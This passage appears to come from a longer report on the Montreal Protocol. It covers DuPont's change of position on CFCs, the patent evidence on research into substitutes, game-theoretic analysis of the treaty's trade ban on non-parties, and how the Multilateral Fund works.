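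By 1986 the discovery of the ozone hole had revived public concern. CFC use was also growing again, because growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the fall in aerosols. That June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran atmospheric models that allowed for this growth and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless industry acted first.

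DuPont's senior managers accepted the scientists' conclusion that production should not rise above its existing level. In September 1986, the company announced its support for a protocol to limit CFC emissions worldwide. It still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, and it did not call for cuts. It also said that neither the market nor regulation had given companies a reason to commercialise substitutes, and that companies could introduce them in volume in about five years with the right incentives.

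Maxwell and Briscoe regard this as the decisive moment in the controversy. Even a freeze would have made clear to customers in growing markets that they could not rely on CFCs, and producers understood that a phase-out would probably follow. The industry also weakened its best argument against deeper cuts by conceding that substitutes were about five years away.

### Why DuPont wanted a worldwide limit

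If the United States had limited CFCs alone, DuPont would have had to switch to substitutes while its rival did not. In the table, DuPont then gets −1 and the rival gets 4, whereas a worldwide limit gives DuPont 3. Once American rules looked likely, DuPont therefore had more to gain from a treaty than if the alternative had been no regulation.

The table overstates the danger from imported CFCs. CFCs were cheap but expensive to transport, so companies made them close to their customers, and Congress could have banned imports. But under an American rule, DuPont would have had to recover the cost of its new plants from the American market, while manufacturers abroad went on making refrigerators and electronics with cheaper CFCs. The aerosol ban had already put DuPont under regulation that its competitors did not face. In its 1986 statement, the company said that control measures raised significant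 questions of trade and economic equity, and that only cooperation among countries would work. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, its support for the Protocol depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

The Council of Economic Advisers gave Reagan the same warning about competition. David Doniger, who worked on the issue at NRDC, says in NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* that the settlement gave environmentalists leverage over the international talks as well as over EPA because of this concern. Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, gave another reason for not going first. He said in December 1987 that some countries might decide they did not need to join the treaty if the agency imposed the limits independently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

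DuPont wanted the transition to be slow as well as worldwide. The EPA and environmental groups were pressing for a complete phase-out within ten years, while the company preferred twenty to thirty. It accepted the 50% cut agreed in Montreal because American law might otherwise have required more.

### The decision to stop production

On 4 March 1988 Heckert wrote to US senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts in emissions. Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists reviewing ozone measurements, reported that ozone levels over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by as much as 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production, and in less than a week the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

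DuPont said it had based the decision on science. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Joseph Glas, who ran the division that made CFCs, attributed the company's position to the best available scientific information.

Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the managers had already worked out the commercial consequences in 1986, and that the 1988 decision only sped up a transition they had begun. Managers also expected the panel's findings to bring stricter rules soon. One vice-president argued that other producers would withdraw from CFCs if DuPont did not, and that DuPont should get the credit for being first. An ICI executive denied that this was a major change, since everyone could see that CFCs would eventually disappear.

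The new evidence explains the timing of the March 1988 announcement better than the commercial argument does, because the prospects for substitutes had not improved that month and were still uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year and reported that substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away. DuPont had recently tested a promising replacement for a solvent used in electronics and found it highly toxic to laboratory animals. But the company would have found it much harder to respond to the panel's report if it had expected to give up CFCs with nothing to sell in their place.

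### Profit or the threat of regulation

Greenpeace describes the same history as a strategy of denial, delay and domination. It argues that DuPont resisted for as long as it could while making sure it would control the market for replacements once regulation came. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026), a business-school case study, is almost as critical. It describes nearly two decades of wavering before March 1988, although Molina and Rowland had published their warning only 14 years earlier.

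The delay is well documented, but DuPont's decision to stop research on substitutes is harder to reconcile with a long-standing plan to dominate the market for them. Greenpeace also quotes Mostafa Tolba, then head of the UN Environment Programme, who thought that chemical companies supported the treaty because CFCs were no longer under patent. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. The timing supports their account, because any patents on the original CFCs of around 1930 would have expired decades before 1986.

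The timing also counts against the view that the prospect of profit was the main cause. Margins on CFCs were already poor in 1980, and substitutes would have sold for higher prices if CFCs had disappeared. If that prospect had been enough, DuPont would have asked for a worldwide limit then. Instead it organised a lobby against regulation.

The game fits this better with a small change. Suppose DuPont expected only to break even on substitutes under a worldwide limit, so that a treaty would give it 0 rather than 3. It would then prefer no regulation (1) to a treaty (0), and a treaty to an American rule (−1). If the chance of an American rule without a treaty is *p*, DuPont's expected payoff without a treaty is (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. This is less than 0 when *p* is more than one half, so DuPont would then prefer a treaty. On this account DuPont opposed limits in the early 1980s because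 American rules seemed unlikely, and it supported them in 1986 because the ozone hole, the growth in emissions and NRDC's lawsuit had made such rules probable.

The threat of regulation therefore better explains when DuPont changed sides, but the company's commercial prospects help explain how fast it was willing to phase out CFCs. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry predictions of this kind. By 1991, with its substitutes closer to market, DuPont was urging EPA to speed up the phase-out. Glas had said openly that, with 70% of a $3 billion CFC market about to disappear, there was "a tremendous market potential".

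The profits were less certain than he suggested. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or redesigned their processes so that circuit boards needed no cleaning, rather than wait for a new solvent from DuPont. As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress also set limits on HCFCs, which DuPont had hoped would meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs. These setbacks suggest that DuPont was taking a risk, but they do not refute Maxwell and Briscoe, since the company acted on what it expected in 1986. It could afford the risk because CFCs brought in only 2.2% of its revenue that year.

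### The influence of scientists

Like Grundmann, the political scientist Peter Haas gives most of the credit to a group of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. He calls it an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what governments should do about it. Drawing on more than 35 interviews, Haas argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that its members influenced both the United States government and DuPont, and so changed the situation that other governments and companies faced. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina, Rowland, Farman, Benedick and Robert Watson of NASA among the people Haas had in mind.

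McFarland's career shows one way such influence could reach a company. According to his testimony to a congressional committee (McFarland, 2007), he studied atmospheric ozone at NOAA before joining DuPont in 1983. He then took part in both the 1986 review and the 1988 panel. A company without such a scientist might have dismissed the same evidence for longer.

Haas's account explains less well how much DuPont was prepared to do. In 1986 the company supported only a limit on the growth of CFCs, while EPA officials wanted deep cuts. DuPont's managers had to consider what scientists told them CFCs were likely to do to the ozone layer, what regulators would do next, and what the company could sell instead. Haas disagrees with Maxwell and Briscoe mainly about which of these mattered more, and DuPont's behaviour partly supports both accounts.

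### Whether substitutes existed before the treaty

European producers suspected that DuPont had supported limits because it had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a worldwide limit, but only one that left room for further growth, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the European companies had the same long-term interest as DuPont in a market for substitutes, but recognised it later.

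If substitutes were ready by 1987, the Protocol mostly required what companies were about to do anyway. Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. Benedick, however, thought the treaty had pushed industry in directions that had seemed impossible two years earlier.

Dugoua, an economist, tested these claims by counting patents and scientific articles. She searched US patents and a large collection of journals for every known name of the 14 chemicals that industry and scientists considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. About 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles mentioned at least one of these chemicals. Mentions were low and roughly flat until 1987, then rose sharply.

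A rise after 1987 could reflect more chemical research in general, so Dugoua compared CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, which are industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. She selected the 28 pollutants whose numbers had followed the most similar trend before 1987. She then measured how much more the numbers for CFC substitutes rose than those for the pollutants, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

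Many patents mention several substitutes, and the method just described counts such a patent once for each. She therefore repeated the test with all 14 substitutes combined, and compared them with a synthetic control, which is a mix of pollutants weighted to match the substitutes' earlier patent counts.

| Estimated increase after 1987 | Patents | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | about 400% | about 500–576% |
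| Synthetic control | about 135% | about 177% |

The two sets of estimates differ widely, and the lower ones are safer to rely on because they count each document only once. Even these imply that research on substitutes more than doubled. Using a synthetic control, Dugoua estimates that there were 84 more patents a year between 1988 and 1992 than there would otherwise have been.

Dugoua also looked for signs that companies had kept finished inventions secret. Such a company had good reason to patent its invention as soon as the treaty created a market, before a competitor did, which would have produced a burst of applications in the months after September 1987. She found a gradual rise instead, and the difference from the pollutants became statistically significant only in 1989. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, the other large American producer, did apply for some patents that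 later inventors cited heavily. They probably had a head start, but most of their applications came after 1989. Of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before.

The dispute is partly about what counts as an existing substitute. Chemists had known many of these molecules since the 1930s, and one of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. For most of the others, companies still had to test toxicity, find affordable ways to manufacture them and adapt equipment to use them. HFC-134a, the leading candidate for refrigerators and car air conditioning, appeared in about one patent a year before 1987 and about thirty a year from then until 1990. In 1988 the industry did not expect to produce it commercially before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. Falkner reports that the company spent more than $30 million on substitutes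 in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

This is strong evidence against the idea that companies had only to bring finished products to market. It is less conclusive about the treaty. Dugoua compares what happened with a world in which governments hardly limited CFCs, and her estimates include the effects of the later amendments and the American legislation of 1990. They also include any effect of the Ozone Trends Panel's report, which had no equivalent for benzene or formaldehyde. She shows that patents rose just as much for substitutes that consumers never encountered, which makes public pressure an unlikely cause. But the report could also have increased research by convincing companies that stricter rules were coming. DuPont had revived its own programme in 1986, before there was a treaty. Regulation, or the expectation of it, clearly led to more research, but we cannot tell from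 the patents whether American rules alone would have had the same effect.

Dugoua attributes the Protocol's success to both the companies' interests and the design of the treaty, which she sees as a repeated game between countries. The limits of 1987 were modest enough for governments to accept, but meeting them required research, and the research made the next round of cuts cheaper. In the earlier example of countries A and B, this is like reducing the cost of a cut from 3 to 1. The argument works only if companies believed that the first limits would hold. A producer that could escape them by making CFCs in a country outside the treaty had much less reason to invest in substitutes, and Dugoua thinks the Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties did much to prevent this.

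## The view that the ban on trade with non-parties changed the game

The Protocol banned trade in CFCs between parties and non-parties, which made it harder for producers to escape the limits by moving abroad. Scott Barrett thinks the ban also solved the problem of getting countries to join, because it changed each country's best choice from staying out to joining, provided that enough others joined too.

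### Why voluntary agreements stay small or shallow

In the earlier example with ten countries, the agreement had only two members when countries had a lot to gain from cooperating, and eight when they had little to gain. Barrett (1997) proves a general version of this result in *A Theory of International Cooperation*.

Suppose there are *N* identical countries. Each cut is worth *d* to every country and costs *c* to the country that makes it, so if all of them cut, each gets *dN* − *c*. If one country stops, the others can punish it only by stopping too, which leaves them with 0. If they carry on instead, each of them gets *d*(*N* − 1) − *c*, so their threat to stop is believable only if this amount is zero or less. Full cooperation gives each country just *d* more than this amount. Without some other penalty, then, a treaty can hold every country only if it leaves each of them better off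 by at most *d*, which is what one country's cut is worth to each.

Other theorists had shown that any number of countries, if patient enough, could sustain cooperation by threatening to stop cooperating. Barrett objects that this assumes governments cannot renegotiate. Diplomats meet face to face, and if carrying out a threat would hurt every country, they will agree to overlook the offence. Once he allows for renegotiation, the number of countries that can cooperate fully depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, and ranges from fewer than three for some problems to at least 200 for others.

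The same reasoning applies to cheating by members. The worst a party can do is produce as much as it would outside the treaty, so a penalty large enough to stop it from leaving will also stop it from cheating. Barrett concludes that the hard part is getting countries to join a demanding treaty.

Later work has not made the basic result more encouraging. In *On International Cooperation*, Harstad (2024) surveys models of climate agreements and notes that at most three countries take part under common assumptions about costs and benefits. He also notes that larger coalitions are possible when countries also choose how much to invest in technology and how long the agreement lasts.

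Governments can always attract more members to a treaty by requiring less of them. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that every country may belong to a treaty and still free ride, because the treaty requires too little of anyone. The Montreal Protocol attracted its members even though it began with a 50% cut in CFCs and went on to end their production. Barrett argues that countries joined because it penalised outsiders and its members had good reason to carry out the penalty.

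### What Article 4 banned

The penalty is in Article 4 of the treaty. UNEP's *Article 4* gives the 1987 wording. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) traces what happened to each provision.

| Trade with non-parties | What parties had to do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of CFCs and halons | Ban them | From January 1990 |
| Exports of CFCs and halons | Ban them (at first only developing countries had to) | From January 1993 |
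| Imports of products containing these chemicals | Agree on a list, then ban the products on it | List in force in May 1992, bans due within a year |
| Imports of products made with these chemicals but not containing them | Decide whether a ban was feasible | Parties decided against it in 1993 |
| Exports of technology for making or using these chemicals | Discourage them and give no new subsidies | From January 1989 |

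These rules worked together with the limits on each party's own production and consumption. Some negotiators had wanted to limit only one of the two. Suppose a country that makes and uses 100 tonnes of CFCs a year has to halve its production. If the treaty limits nothing else, the country can import the other 50 tonnes from a non-party, and world production does not fall. A limit on consumption prevents this because it counts imports. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that limiting both reduces leakage and so makes countries more willing to join.

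The 1987 text allowed industrial countries to sell CFCs to non-parties, but from 1993 a party could no longer subtract these exports when it calculated its consumption. A country with a limit of 50 tonnes that made 50 and sold 10 to a non-party would have only 40 left for its own use. The OECD notes that this gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers' governments to join. The parties later banned exports to non-parties.

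Finished goods needed a separate rule because the treaty's definition of a controlled substance leaves out chemicals contained in manufactured products (FCDO 1990), so the CFC-12 in an imported refrigerator did not count towards the importing country's consumption. Without a ban on such products, a manufacturer could have moved to a country outside the treaty and shipped its refrigerators back. The parties' list of these products covered refrigerators, air conditioners for buildings and vehicles, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are partly made plastics.

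A ban on goods made with CFCs would have covered much more trade, since factories used these chemicals to make products ranging from electronics to flash-frozen food. The treaty gave the parties five years to decide whether such a ban was practical. In 1993 their technical panel reported that inspectors could find traces of CFCs in some of these goods, but only at great expense. In others, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, no traces would remain. The panel advised against a ban and the parties agreed.

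A country could escape the import bans without joining the treaty if it submitted data on its production and trade and a meeting of the parties found that it complied fully with the treaty's limits. The penalty fell on countries that kept producing CFCs, not on those that merely objected to signing a treaty. Barrett doubts that it would be fair to sanction a country that damages the environment but has no interest in protecting it. He thinks the treaty's payments to developing countries helped make its threat of sanctions fair.

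The parties extended the trade bans to some of the chemicals they added later, though not always at once or in full. They first limited methyl bromide in 1992 but did not agree to ban trade in it with non-parties until 1997, and they did not provide for a ban on products containing it. Where a ban applied, a country that had joined the Protocol but not ratified the relevant amendment counted as a non-party for trade in the added chemicals. By the OECD's count, the Protocol had 163 parties in 1997, but only 116 had ratified the London Amendment of 1990, which added carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform and ten more CFCs. The bans on trade in these chemicals therefore still affected many more countries than the bans on trade in the original ones.

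### A tipping point among 100 countries

In a simple model with 100 identical countries, a cut costs the country that makes it 4 and benefits every country, including that one, by 1, so a country loses 3 by cutting. Without a penalty for outsiders, a voluntary agreement would have at most five members. Each member would gain 1 (5 minus 4), and the 100 countries together would gain 480 out of a possible 9,600.

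Now suppose that parties refuse to trade with outsiders, and that an outsider loses 0.06 for each party. If *k* other countries are parties, an outsider gets *k* from their cuts and loses 0.06*k* in trade, for a total of *k* − 0.06*k*. If it joined, it would get *k* + 1 − 4, or *k* − 3. It does better by joining when 0.06*k* is greater than 3, or *k* is greater than 50.

| Other countries that have joined | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 99 |
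|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from joining** | −3 | 22 | 47 | 72 | 96 |
| **Payoff from staying out** | 0 | 23.5 | 47 | 70.5 | 93.06 |

The tipping point is fifty countries. Each country prefers to stay out when fewer have joined and to join when more have. Zero membership is therefore stable, and so is full membership, because a country that left would save 3 and lose 5.94. Each country gets 96 if all join and nothing if none do. This is the coordination game from the earlier two-country example, with more countries.

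The Protocol's threshold for taking effect helped countries reach the better outcome, because none had to cut while too few others had joined. Suppose the treaty in the example needs 52 ratifications. Once 52 countries have ratified, each party has 51 partners. A party that left would lose 3.06 in trade and save 3, so it stays, and the other 48 countries now do better by joining.

The treaty's actual threshold for taking effect, eleven states with two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, depended mainly on consumption. This made more sense than just counting countries, because an outsider loses more when a large market closes to it than when a small one does. It also meant that the treaty could hardly take effect without both the United States and the European Community, which together accounted for about three-fifths of 1986 consumption among the twenty countries and regions for which the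 OECD gives figures. With Japan, the share was nearly three-quarters.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, describe this clause as a minimum that negotiators set with the tipping point in mind. It may have served that purpose even if nobody had calculated a tipping point, but there is a simpler reason for it. American producers did not want limits that their European competitors escaped, and the clause protected them from that by requiring both sides to join before the treaty took effect.

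A threshold does little to encourage countries to join unless there is a penalty for staying out. In the example, if parties keep trading with outsiders, each of the remaining 48 countries still loses 3 by joining after the treaty takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol also required a minimum number of ratifications but had no trade ban, and Barrett thinks the requirement did little to change how countries behaved.

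### Why outsiders could believe the threat

Refusing to trade usually hurts both sides. If the ban had done the parties more harm than good, outsiders could have expected them to drop it. Barrett argues that the parties had a reason to carry out the ban because of leakage, the shift of CFC production to countries that didn't restrict it. Once the parties restricted CFCs, factories elsewhere could profit by expanding to supply them. A party that kept trading with those countries would lose some of the ozone protection gained from its own cuts, and its companies would lose business to competitors that faced no limits.

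Suppose a party loses 0.02 in business by refusing to trade with an outsider. If nothing else changes, the party is better off trading, so its threat to impose a ban is not credible. But if trade would lead the outsider to expand its production, and the party would lose 0.05 in protection and sales as a result, the party gains 0.03 by imposing the ban. Leakage normally discourages countries from cutting production, because some of what they cut reappears elsewhere, but under the Protocol it also gave them a reason to punish the countries where it would reappear.

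This explains the ban on imports better than the ban on exports. A party that stops selling CFCs to an outsider loses customers and may lead the outsider to build its own factories. That may be why the 1987 text let industrial countries, which accounted for most exports, keep selling to outsiders under the accounting rule.

The treaty's negotiators later disagreed about what Article 4 was for. Duncan Brack, who wrote a book on the Protocol's trade rules, reports that some thought its main purpose was to get as many countries as possible to join. Others thought it was meant to stop industry from moving abroad, and that wider membership was a side effect. In Barrett's account, the two purposes are hard to separate because the wish to keep industry from moving made the threat to outsiders believable.

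An outsider might also retaliate. In the example with 100 countries, suppose each party loses 0.06 in trade for every outsider, just as each outsider does for every party. A country that joins then gives up trade with every country still outside. Joining is worthwhile only when 0.06*k* exceeds 3 plus 0.06(99 − *k*), so the tipping point rises from 50 other parties to between 74 and 75. Barrett and Dannenberg show that with retaliation the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A government that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will then find it safer to stay out.

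Countries outside the treaty had a legal argument against the ban. World trade rules generally forbid a government from treating the same product differently depending on which member country it comes from, and Barrett thinks the ban fairly obviously did this. But the rules allow exceptions to protect health and natural resources, and the parties could point out that outsiders who met the treaty's limits were exempt. The OECD reports that no country had brought a case by 1997, and thinks the treaty's very wide membership made one unlikely.

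### Whether the parties ever imposed the ban

Barrett writes that the trade restrictions "have not been imposed" and that the threat alone changed behaviour. This is true of the ban on goods made with CFCs, which the parties never adopted, but not of the ban on CFCs themselves. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in January 1990, when most developing countries were still outside the treaty, and had to stop exporting to non-parties three years later. The import ban applied without anyone first having to decide to punish a particular country.

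Barrett's point still holds in a weaker form. The parties did impose the trade ban, but probably never for long on a country that mattered much to the ozone layer. Most of the countries outside the treaty in 1990 used few CFCs and probably had few to sell, so the import ban did them little harm. China, India and South Korea had all joined by the time the export ban took effect. The 24 countries still outside in 1997 had about 120 million people between them, and none was an important producer or consumer. Many were newly formed or at war.

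A successful threat would produce that pattern. Barrett compares it with a dispute over steel. In 2003 the European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, because the United States had kept steel tariffs that broke trade rules. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. In that case the timing connects the threat to the change of policy. Few countries would have suffered under Article 4 even if they had joined the protocol for other reasons, so the small number that did does not show that the ban worked.

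The parties also had to deal with Russia, which had already joined but could not meet the deadline for ending production. Barrett says the other parties implicitly threatened to restrict its trade, and that the threat worked. The record up to 1997 is less clear. In July 1996 Russia stopped exporting ozone-depleting substances except to developing countries in the treaty and to other former Soviet states. But the OECD reports that Russia broke the limits in 1996 and was likely to do so again in 1997, and that the parties recommended financial help as well.

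### Laboratory experiments on linking trade to a public good

It is hard to tell from one treaty whether a trade penalty leads countries to cooperate or only makes cooperation possible. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with students at two German universities, who played for money in groups of five. Each student held a red card and a black card and handed one in. Handing in the red card contributed to a public good, as cutting CFCs does, though the instructions mentioned neither trade nor public goods.

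In the ordinary version of the game, a player earned 3 more tokens by handing in black, whatever the others did. In the linked version, contributors and non-contributors also lost their gains from trade with each other. The experimenters made these gains large for some groups and small for others. The linked game paid the following numbers of tokens.

| Other players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
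|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large trade gains:** contribute | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| **Large trade gains:** do not contribute | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| **Small trade gains:** contribute | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| **Small trade gains:** do not contribute | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

When gains from trade were large, players earned more by contributing if at least three of the other four did too. When the gains were small, they earned more by contributing only if all four others did. A player who contributed alone earned just 2 tokens in either case.

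Every group played five rounds of the ordinary game, then voted four times, each time choosing which version to play for the next five rounds. Under the "unilateral" rule, a single vote was enough to bring in the linked game, and everyone remained free to play either card. The "multilateral" rule was closer to a treaty with a threshold. It required three votes out of five when trade gains were large and four when they were small, and anyone who had voted for the linked game had to contribute for all five rounds. Twenty groups played under each combination of rule and trade gains, for a total of 400 students.

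| | Groups choosing the linked game, first vote | Groups choosing it, last vote | Contributions in linked groups after last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, large trade gains | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Multilateral, large trade gains | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Unilateral, small trade gains | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Multilateral, small trade gains | 40% | 75% | 100% |

In the opening rounds, before any group could link the two issues, players contributed between 40% and 46% of the time. Linking therefore raised contributions a great deal, but it did not always make the players better off. Under the unilateral rule with small trade gains, groups in the linked game never earned significantly more than groups in the ordinary game, because players who failed to coordinate also lost their trade. In 15 of the 18 cases where a group under the unilateral rule failed to coordinate, it kept failing or gave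 up on linking.

Under the multilateral rule, groups were slower to try the linked game but nearly always succeeded once they did. On average they earned more than the unilateral groups when trade gains were small, and about the same when they were large. Another version, run with 200 more students, required the same number of votes but did not oblige anyone to contribute, and it did no better than the unilateral rule. The multilateral rule helped because its commitment assured each player that enough of the others would contribute.

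These results support the idea that a trade ban works better with a binding threshold than without one. They do not test whether countries would carry out the ban, because the payoffs already included the lost trade and no player had to decide whether to impose it. The players were also identical, whereas the countries outside the Protocol differed greatly in how much they stood to lose.

### Which countries the ban brought in

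South Korea, which joined the Protocol in 1992, is the case that supporters of Barrett's view cite most often, and the facts in OECD make it a strong one. The country was on its way to making all the CFCs it needed, with domestic production rising from 36% of consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990. Early estimates of the cost of switching to substitutes were also much higher than the aid it could expect. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and its main markets were the United States and Europe.

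Electronics factories used CFCs mainly as solvents, so many of these exports would have come under the ban on goods made with CFCs. The parties rejected that ban a year later as impractical, so if South Korea joined to protect its electronics exports, it was responding to a threat they could not carry out. The threat could still have influenced its decision, since nobody knew in 1992 what the technical panel would conclude. South Korea had other reasons to join. As a developing country it could expect later deadlines and technical help, and large multinational companies were already moving away from CFCs. Joining did not require rapid cuts either, and in 1994 its consumption of CFCs and halons was still 15% higher than in 1986.

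Taiwan also exported electronics. It could not become a party because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it still adopted controls on CFCs. It had no access to the treaty's fund, so its decision is easier to attribute to the trade ban than South Korea's is. However, companies that sold to American and European buyers may have wanted to give up CFCs even without the ban.

Foreign customers could put pressure on exporters even without the trade ban in Article 4. China's refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that had switched to CFC-free technology sold more abroad. The ban on refrigerators containing CFCs cannot have caused this directly, because the parties' list of banned products did not take effect until May 1992. Importers may have been preparing for the ban, or consumers in the main markets may have stopped wanting such refrigerators.

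China and India are the clearest evidence that the ban was not enough. Both stayed out despite it, and joined only after industrial countries had agreed to pay developing countries' costs. They had nearly 40% of the world's people, so they could expect to build industries that did not depend on foreign buyers or suppliers. In the example with 100 countries, suppose one country loses only 0.02, rather than 0.06, for each party that refuses to trade with it. Even if all 99 others are in the treaty, that country saves 3 by staying out and loses only 1.98, so it has no tipping point. Large countries like China and India could also do the most damage from outside the treaty. China's consumption of CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994, and India's almost tripled.

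Smaller developing countries had more to fear from the ban, yet very few apart from Mexico joined before the parties met in London in 1990. Membership then grew quickly. Those who credit the payments can point to the fund created at the London meeting. But the same meeting also agreed to forbid all parties, not only developing ones, to export CFCs to non-parties from 1993. Countries that imported their CFCs therefore gained two reasons to join at once, the money and the supply. The dates of joining alone cannot separate such influences. Statistical studies of when countries ratified have tried to do so.

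Brack concluded in 1996 that the trade rules had contributed significantly to the treaty's membership. The OECD agrees but thinks the rules' effect depended on payments from the treaty's fund. In its account, the payments brought in China and India, and the market left outside the treaty was then so small that nearly every other country was better off joining.

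## The view that payments and later deadlines brought in developing countries

China and India at first stayed out despite the trade ban. Industrial countries persuaded them to join by offering ten extra years to meet the limits and, later, a fund to pay for the switch to substitutes. If these concessions were decisive, a treaty without them would have covered mainly the countries that already used CFCs heavily, and its benefits would have shrunk as other countries industrialised.

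### Why low consumption gave China and India influence

In the late 1980s the average American used more than a kilogram of CFCs a year, while the average person in China or India used well under a tenth of a kilogram. The Chinese and Indian governments expected rapid growth. Millions of families in the two countries were about to buy their first refrigerator, and CFCs were the cheapest way to cool and insulate it.

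Article 5 of the 1987 treaty let developing countries delay their cuts for ten years if they used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year. China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them, so at that ceiling they would have used 570,000 tonnes a year. The world used about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs in 1986. Even if industrial countries had accounted for all of it, halving their use would have cut only 550,000 tonnes. Rising use in China and India could therefore have cancelled the entire cut agreed in Montreal without breaking any rule, and outside the treaty the two countries faced no ceiling.

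After the grace period, an Article 5 country had to freeze its CFC use at its average for 1995–1997, or at 0.3 kg per person if that was lower, and then halve it. The parties later tightened this schedule. The final version required a freeze in July 1999, cuts of 50% by 2005 and 85% by 2007, and an end to CFCs by 2010, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

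### The London bargain of 1990

A later deadline reduces the present value of a cost but does not eliminate it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a cost of 10 due in ten years is equivalent to about 6 today. China and India would still have had to scrap equipment and buy substitutes, mostly from a few foreign companies, to deal with damage that other countries had caused. The 1987 treaty promised developing countries help with finance and technology but specified no amount. In 1989 the Chinese and Indian governments called for a dedicated fund.

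The parties agreed to create a fund at their meeting in London in June 1990. They set its budget for the first three years at $160 million and promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later, which brought the budget to $240 million. Because of this condition, donors did not have to raise the extra money unless the two countries joined, and smaller recipients did not have to share the original $160 million with two very large ones.

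The United States still opposed new money that spring, partly because it feared setting a precedent for climate change. It dropped its opposition shortly before the meeting, and the parties stated in the treaty that the arrangement would not prejudge any future ones for other environmental problems.

The London Amendment also tied developing countries' obligations to the money. If an Article 5 country had taken all practicable steps but still could not meet a limit because the promised help fell short, it could notify the treaty's secretariat. The other parties then had to consider its case and could not start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime. Donors who failed to pay therefore risked losing the cuts their money was meant to fund.

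### How the Multilateral Fund works

Only countries outside the Article 5 group have to pay into the Multilateral Fund. Each country's share follows the United Nations budget scale, which depends mainly on national income, with a maximum of 22% for any one country. Donors can pay in cash or promissory notes, or run some projects themselves and count the expense as a contribution.

The Fund pays the "agreed incremental cost" of giving up a chemical, meaning what a company or government has to spend beyond what it would have spent without the treaty. The parties' list of eligible costs includes new equipment, patents and royalties, training, imported substitutes, the early retirement of machinery, and the recycling and destruction of old chemicals.

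Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year. Converting it costs $600,000, but the owners would have spent $100,000 of that on replacing worn-out machinery anyway. The substitute adds $160,000 to running costs over the limited period that the Fund covers, so the incremental cost is $660,000. The Fund does not cover the share of this cost that corresponds to foreign ownership, so if a foreign company owns a quarter of the factory, the grant falls to $495,000. The grant works out to $9.90 for each kilogram of annual CFC use that the project ends, which the Fund can compare with its ceiling for that industry.

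A committee of 14 governments, seven from donor countries and seven from Article 5 countries, decides which projects to approve. It normally decides by consensus. If it votes, a proposal needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither group can outvote the other. Donors have much more control at the World Bank, where a country's votes depend largely on its financial stake.

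The World Bank and three UN agencies carry out most of the projects. Some projects convert or close factories. In 1999, for example, the committee agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to end their CFC production. Other projects pay for national ozone offices or train refrigeration technicians and customs officers. According to the Multilateral Fund, the committee approved $138.2 million in 2025, including $57.8 million for HCFC projects and $52.6 million for HFC projects.

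At first the committee mostly paid for one factory at a time. It later moved to multi-year agreements, in which a government commits to national limits and receives the money in instalments. A country that abandons its plan after the first payment therefore gives up the rest. In HCFC plans, the committee pays a tenth of the money for servicing refrigeration equipment only in the final year.

### What the Fund has cost and who is still paying

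By December 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, and 87% of the projects were complete. That sum is very little compared with what donors expected to gain. EPA's estimates imply that other countries' cuts were worth about $2,200 billion to the United States alone. Much of that gain came from cuts in other industrial countries, but even a hundredth of it would be about five times the Fund's total.

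The parties agree on a new budget every three years. These are some of the budgets, in millions of dollars.

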